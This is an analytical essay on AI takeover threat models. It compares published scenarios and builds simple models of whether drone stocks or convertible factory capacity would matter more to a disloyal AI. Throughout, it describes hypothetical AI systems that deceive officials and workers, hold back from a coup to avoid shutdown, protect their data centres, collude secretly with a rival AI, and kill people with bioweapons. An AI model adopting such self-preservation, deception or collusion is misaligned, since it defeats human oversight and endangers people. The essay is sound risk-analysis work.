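The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company loses control of its AI systems. By December 2027 its newest system, Agent-5, is advising senior officials. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it limits itself to lobbying and office politics.

The factories come later, in 2028, after Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let an AI plan production. The zones convert existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War, and by the end of the year they are making a million robots a month. Some of the new capacity is used to make weapons or consumer goods, but most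 is used to build more factories. In mid-2030 the AI that has replaced both countries' systems kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to find the survivors.

Whether a million robots a month is ambitious depends on the type of robot. The world already makes about 1.3 million drones a month. But a million humanoids a month, or 12 million a year, would be more than the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible at the end of 2030, two years later than in *AI 2027*. That scenario has a mixture of robots and a superintelligent planner, which their estimate leaves out.

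In *AI 2027*, China's factories barely affect the outcome. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2027 and American companies have 70 per cent, so China's leading AI company works at about half the pace of its American rival. China's only advantage in the race is that nearly all its computing power serves one company. In the scenario, people probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, before the robot factories exist. The AI wins because people trust it and it gives them good advice, and the factories later allow it to do without them.

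Forethought gives industry a larger role, since it expects many routes to takeover to involve new physical infrastructure. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote its note, think that AI would first direct human workers, who might wear phones or other sensors so that it could watch and advise them. They estimate a tenfold rise in output by assuming that workers become twice as productive, organisations three times as productive and manual workers twice as numerous, then multiplying these and rounding down. They expect robots to replace the workers only later. Even after engineers had perfected a humanoid, factories would, they expect, need years to make millions. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that a country ahead in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage.

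Chinese robots matter most in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In the story, China has 200 million robots by early 2032 and makes another 100 million a year at about $2,000 each. The United States has spent as much, but its robots cost $10,000 each, so it has only 40 million. Dean wrote the story in three days and calls it poorly researched. China had 2 million industrial robots in 2024, and its stock would have to grow by nearly 80 per cent a year for eight years to reach 200 million.

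The story then splits into two endings. If AI improves very quickly, the United States wins the race because it has more computing power, and people lose control of the AI. If AI improves more slowly, China's robots help it build chip factories, overtake the United States in AI chips and win. The Chinese government then puts nearly a billion robots under a superintelligent AI that stays loyal to the government.

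Dean argues that slow progress gives China time to use its factories and researchers time to learn how to control AI. If he is right, Chinese robots matter most in the scenarios where a takeover is least likely, which is a reason not to treat their number as a direct measure of takeover risk. But the link between Chinese robots and lower risk is weak, because Dean doesn't think China is inherently better at preventing a takeover, and a slow race could also end with a disloyal AI in charge of a billion robots.

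The newest of these scenarios, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the deal depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips and moving them to data centres that both countries can audit.

Plan A treats industry mainly as a source of imbalance between states. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese one by 100 per cent, the ratio between them would shift ninefold in ten years, and one country could crush the other. The two governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that both monitor. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says they also limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. A footnote to the scenario also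 mentions negotiated limits on robot production. *A short summary of AI 2040* praises the plan but says it could explain its robotics forecasts in more detail.

In Plan A, if the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it. The robots and factories would presumably survive, so a new race would begin with far more capacity that could be converted to military use than the last one did. An analysis based on Plan A should therefore count factories as well as chips.

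### How soon new output would exceed the stock

The published case for counting factories comes mostly from writing about war. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping*, a 2025 forum post, argues that military doctrine should prioritize mass production of drones. It cites the British army, which had fewer than 450 FPV drones in August 2024, when a single Ukrainian factory was making 40,000 a month. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) lists drone-manufacturing capacity among the main determinants of future military power. Neither discusses an AI that acts against its own government.

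The simple model that compared two imaginary countries earlier can also show when their argument would carry over to a takeover, though none of these authors uses it. With a fielded stock S, civilian output K per year, a convertible share c and a conversion delay L, new output equals the stock at time T, when

cK(T − L) = S, so T = L + S/(cK)

Suppose a country has 1 million military drones and makes 10 million civilian ones a year. It can convert 30 per cent of that output to military drones after a three-month delay. The converted factories then make 250,000 drones a month and match the original stock after four more months, so T is seven months. The output of 10 million is realistic for China, since Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. The other numbers are illustrative.

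| Case | Change from the first case | T |
|---|---|---|
| First case | None | 7 months |
| Slow conversion | Delay of 12 months | 16 months |
| Little to convert | Convertible share of 5 per cent | 27 months |
| Small stock | 100,000 military drones | 3.4 months |
| Small industry | 1 million civilian drones a year | 43 months |

In the first case, a takeover that lasted less than three months would depend entirely on the existing stock of one million drones. One that lasted a year would also have 2.25 million new drones, about 70 per cent of the total.

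The published evidence is consistent with China having anywhere from 20,000 to 500,000 small military drones, but this uncertainty matters little. If China can make 500,000 a month, as Bloomberg Intelligence thinks, new output would match even the larger stock within a month of conversion. If conversion takes three months, T would be between three and four months. A researcher would learn more by finding out how long conversion takes than by estimating the stock more precisely.

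T does not measure strength, however. About 500 American companies together make fewer than 100,000 drones a year. If they could convert 30 per cent of that output to military drones, also after three months, they would take a little over eight months to match the 13,440 drones that the Pentagon had received by late August 2026. That is only about twice as long as China would take, but after a year American factories would have made 22,500 new military drones and Chinese factories 4.5 million.

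The model also leaves out losses. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At that rate, a stock of 1 million would last 50 to 100 days. At the higher rate, it would run out about 40 days before factories that took three months to convert produced anything. A human or AI combatant needs enough stock to last until its factories are ready, so a country with huge factories and almost no stock could lose before then.

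The delay can also begin before the AI turns on people. In *AI 2027*, people fund and help build the robot economy for about two years before that happens. By then, much of the capacity that was convertible in early 2028 has already been used to build machines, so the AI faces no further delay. The number of existing machines therefore shows what an AI could use today, while convertible capacity shows how quickly that number could rise if governments started an arms race. A takeover analysis that looks several years ahead needs both measures.

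### Who would do the work

Human workers and managers can refuse to cooperate, and China's factories could not run for long without them. If the staff of a drone plant learned that an AI was using them against their own government, many would walk out. Truck drivers and electricians could stop the plant too, even if its own staff stayed.

But the workers in *AI 2027* never find out that they are helping an AI take over. People who have lost their jobs take highly paid work in the new zones, where Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Both they and the generals think they are helping their country keep up with a rival. Workers' refusal would therefore limit an open takeover much more than a hidden one. An AI could keep its human workers for as long as it could pass off its plans as national defence, which might not be difficult in an arms race.

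People can refuse to operate weapons as well, which weakens the case for using the number of deployed weapons as the measure. But small drones are probably easier to automate than the factories that make them, because the drones need only new software, while replacing factory workers requires many new robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery if it had any. If so, a lack of machines would limit it more than a lack of skill, and existing drones would become useful to it sooner than existing factories.

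An AI would also need someone with the authority to order a conversion. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China has considerable capacity to direct companies and mobilise industry, and that the United States has much less. He is criticising Plan A, which he thinks credits each country with the other's strengths. He doesn't extend the point to takeover, but it suggests that an AI that had won the trust of a few Chinese leaders could redirect many factories through them, while in the United States it might have to win over dozens of companies. The same chain of command would let Chinese leaders stop the factories quickly if they became suspicious.

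### Short range and weak weapons

Small drones may be poor weapons for seizing a country, as several commenters on the post about NATO argued. Cheap drones are slow and short-ranged, and jamming often forces pilots to control them through a fibre-optic cable a few miles long. They cannot dig a trench or hold a street, so after they clear a position, people and vehicles still have to move forward to occupy it, exposed to the defenders' drones. Converted factories would also have to get warheads elsewhere.

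One commenter used a toy example to explain why expendable drones might favour the defender. Because many tanks can fire at each target, an army of 100 tanks might destroy 10 enemy tanks and lose only one, leaving it almost as strong for the next battle. An army of 100 one-way drones that uses up 10 to destroy 10 has only 90 left. An attacker's superiority in tanks therefore grows with each battle, while an attacker using drones runs out of them unless factories keep replacing them.

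Others in the thread replied that drones are getting better at holding ground. Pilots already fly quadcopters inside buildings and land them to save power while waiting in ambush. Armies have also begun to use ground robots, but none of these improvements yet replaces a garrison.

A weapon that favours defenders could still be useful to an AI. Agent-5 is deterred from a coup in 2027 by the risk that people will switch it off, so it would need to protect its data centres and power supply long before it needed to conquer anything. Short-range drones would suit that task better than an invasion. But data centres are hard to protect because they depend on power lines, cooling and spare parts from far beyond a small drone's range. This argument is an inference from the scenario and the comments, and nobody seems to have tested it in a war game.

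### Nuclear weapons

Ferguson sets nuclear weapons aside before listing what military power will depend on, but a takeover analysis can't do that. A reader of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* objected that nuclear weapons would cancel much of China's industrial lead. To be safe, China would have to stop every kind of attack a desperate rival could devise, including smuggled bombs and engineered diseases, and missile interceptors would stop only some of them. The reader compared this with 1994, when the United States decided against attacking the nuclear facilities of North Korea, a far weaker country whose artillery could destroy Seoul. In Dean's story, by contrast, a superintelligent AI builds an air defence over all of China that can stop long-range missiles, and the United States surrenders.

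The objection is strong for a war between states, where each government can threaten something the other wants to keep, but weaker for a takeover from within. If an AI running in American data centres turned against the American government, a nuclear strike on those data centres would hit the government's own territory, and cutting off their electricity would be a far better option while it was still possible. In the interview about Plan A, Kokotajlo says that nuclear weapons are of little use in a country's internal politics, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective there.

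Nuclear arsenals also strengthen the case for looking at weapons in service, because an AI that gained authority over them could threaten a government without any drone factories. Until AI systems are given that authority, the procedures for launching a missile matter more than the number of missiles. Even under the cautious Plan A, AI systems eventually get control of nuclear weapons, though only once researchers are very sure that the systems are safe, perhaps around 2040.

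### Routes that need neither

An AI might take control without robots or weapons of its own. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains most of its control by being the best adviser officials have ever had. By late 2029 it has captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist even if it turned on them. The later killing depends on biology, where Kokotajlo thinks attackers may have the advantage over defenders. Neither the number of drones in service nor the number China could make would give much warning of such a takeover.

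If a takeover left nobody to repair power stations or make chips, the AI would stop working unless robots could do those jobs. An AI that wanted to survive without people would therefore have a reason to wait until robots could run an economy. *AI 2027* instead attributes the AI's long wait to a wish to be certain of winning, but the two reasons are compatible.

If that is right, humanoids, factory robots, chip plants and power stations would be better indicators than drones for this kind of takeover, because an AI without human help would need all of them. China's lead in robots would then matter more than its lead in camera drones. But no country is close to an economy that runs without people, and most humanoids still cannot do useful work unaided. An AI that left people alive and obedient would need far fewer robots, since it could still use human labour.

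### American AI and Chinese factories

If the strongest AI models are American and the largest factories are Chinese, no AI system has both advantages. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese AI combine them through a secret bargain. The Chinese AI recognises that Agent-5 is disloyal because it would behave the same way itself. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor, which inherits the computing power and factories of both countries.

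Comparing China with the West would then no longer matter, since one system would control the combined total. But this would require two disloyal AI systems, each with great influence over its government, that could trust each other enough to cooperate. In *AI 2027*, the successor takes over gradually, which partly solves the problem of trust. If one side cheated when the change was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that the successor already ran. This might work between superintelligent systems, but it is much less likely to work between systems like today's.

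An American AI could also get Chinese machines through ordinary trade. An American AI company could buy Chinese robots, or an AI could order parts through firms that didn't know its purpose. But trade would not give it control of the factories, and China could stop the shipments, as it stopped Skydio's batteries. Large orders for military goods would also attract attention. Trade could therefore add to the machines available in the United States over several years, but it would not let an American AI use China's convertible capacity in a crisis.

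The most likely link between AI and China's factories is that China puts its own AI in charge of them, which has already begun on a small scale. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a team of UBTech humanoid robots at a factory of the Chinese electric-car maker Zeekr. A model based on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese AI system, directed the robots as they lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality. They were the first publicly known humanoids to work as a coordinated team on a wide range of tasks in a real factory.

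The example shows that the AI in Chinese factories only has to be good enough for the job, even if it isn't the best in the world, though a few robots moving boxes are a long way from an AI that runs a country's industry. Most takeover scenarios focus on the most capable system, which is presumed to be American. A somewhat weaker Chinese system with authority over far more factories might be just as dangerous, depending on how much extra intelligence can make up for a lack of machines. The scenarios differ on that, and there is little evidence either way.

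An American AI might instead persuade the United States to build more factories, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Forethought's tenfold gain would raise American output from just under 100,000 drones a year to about 1 million, a sixth of what Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China could make. The United States could catch up over several doublings if China stood still, but in *AI 2027* China also builds special economic zones.

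### Machines already sold

Drones and robots that civilians already own fit neither measure, because they aren't military stock and no factory has to be converted to make them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, treat them as a systemic weakness and warn that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile state or an AI that nobody controls. The world's robots already far outnumber the American federal employees and soldiers who would have to protect the public from them.

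Civilian machines would matter most in a sudden takeover, because factories would take too long to convert. Counting them would also change the comparison between countries, since a machine would count for the country where it is located rather than the one that made it. A Chinese-made drone in Ohio would add to the American total. Vermeer and colleagues think Chinese dominance of the robot market would add to the risk, since it could expose American buyers to spying and sabotage.

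However, the raw totals greatly exaggerate the danger. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners, and a toy drone flies for only a few minutes before someone has to charge it. The RAND paper is mainly about future robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers, a combination few robots have today. It recommends building safety and security into robots from the start, favouring specialised designs over general-purpose ones, and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. It calls on governments to begin now because waiting until the robots are widespread would probably be too late.

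### A combined measure

Ferguson comes close to a combined measure of military power, listing drone manufacturing, AI capability, access to training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them. He thinks China benefits most from the change but is badly short of military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979. He made the list to compare rival states. It leaves out the time needed to turn factory capacity into weapons, and it counts a government's ability to deploy AI as a strength, although rapid deployment could also make a takeover easier.

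A version for takeover analysis could estimate the number of machines that an AI could use within a given time H:

usable machines = gS + a × w × f × cK(H − L)

The first term is the fraction g of the existing stock that the AI could operate. The second term applies only once H is longer than the delay L, and it scales down new output by three fractions. Of these, a is the fraction of factories whose owners or officials would follow the AI's orders, w is the fraction of work that would continue if unwilling people left, and f is the fraction of output that would continue without foreign components. This formula is new and untested, and nobody has measured most of its variables.

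Rough guesses show which of them matter. Suppose an AI has captured the government, so a is 1, and foreign trade then stops. Assume that China keeps 90 per cent of its drone output and the United States keeps 40 per cent, that both have a three-month delay, and that H is one year. If workers refuse to cooperate, assume that 2 per cent of the work continues.

| Small drones available after one year | China | United States |
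|---|---|---|
| Existing stock, if the AI can fly all of it | 20,000–500,000 | At least 13,440 |
| New output if workers cooperate | About 4 million | 9,000 |
| New output if workers refuse | About 81,000 | 180 |

In China, the factories matter far more than the existing stock of drones as long as people keep working. If they stop, which matters more depends on how many drones the army already has, which outsiders don't know. In the United States, the existing stock is larger than a year's output whether or not people keep working, because the industry is small and relies heavily on foreign parts. Over two years, American output with willing workers would reach about 21,000 drones, more than the existing stock. The best measure can therefore differ between countries, and even between two takeovers in the same country.

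Multiplying the terms has drawbacks. They overlap, since a manager who disobeys orders reduces both a and w. A single score would also hide the difference between a country with many factories that an AI could not direct and one with few factories that it could. The formula is more useful as a list of things to find out than as a score. Kitchen's advice to assess each domain separately also applies, so researchers would need to use the formula once each for drones, ground robots and humanoids.

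It also gives them a reason to study how factories run as well as how much they make. In this example, changing w from 1 to 1/50 reduces China's new output by about 4 million drones, a far larger change than any plausible error in its stock would make. Production statistics don't include w. A researcher could start by finding out how many hours each of a few plants can run unattended, who delivers its parts, and how quickly its managers could shut it down.
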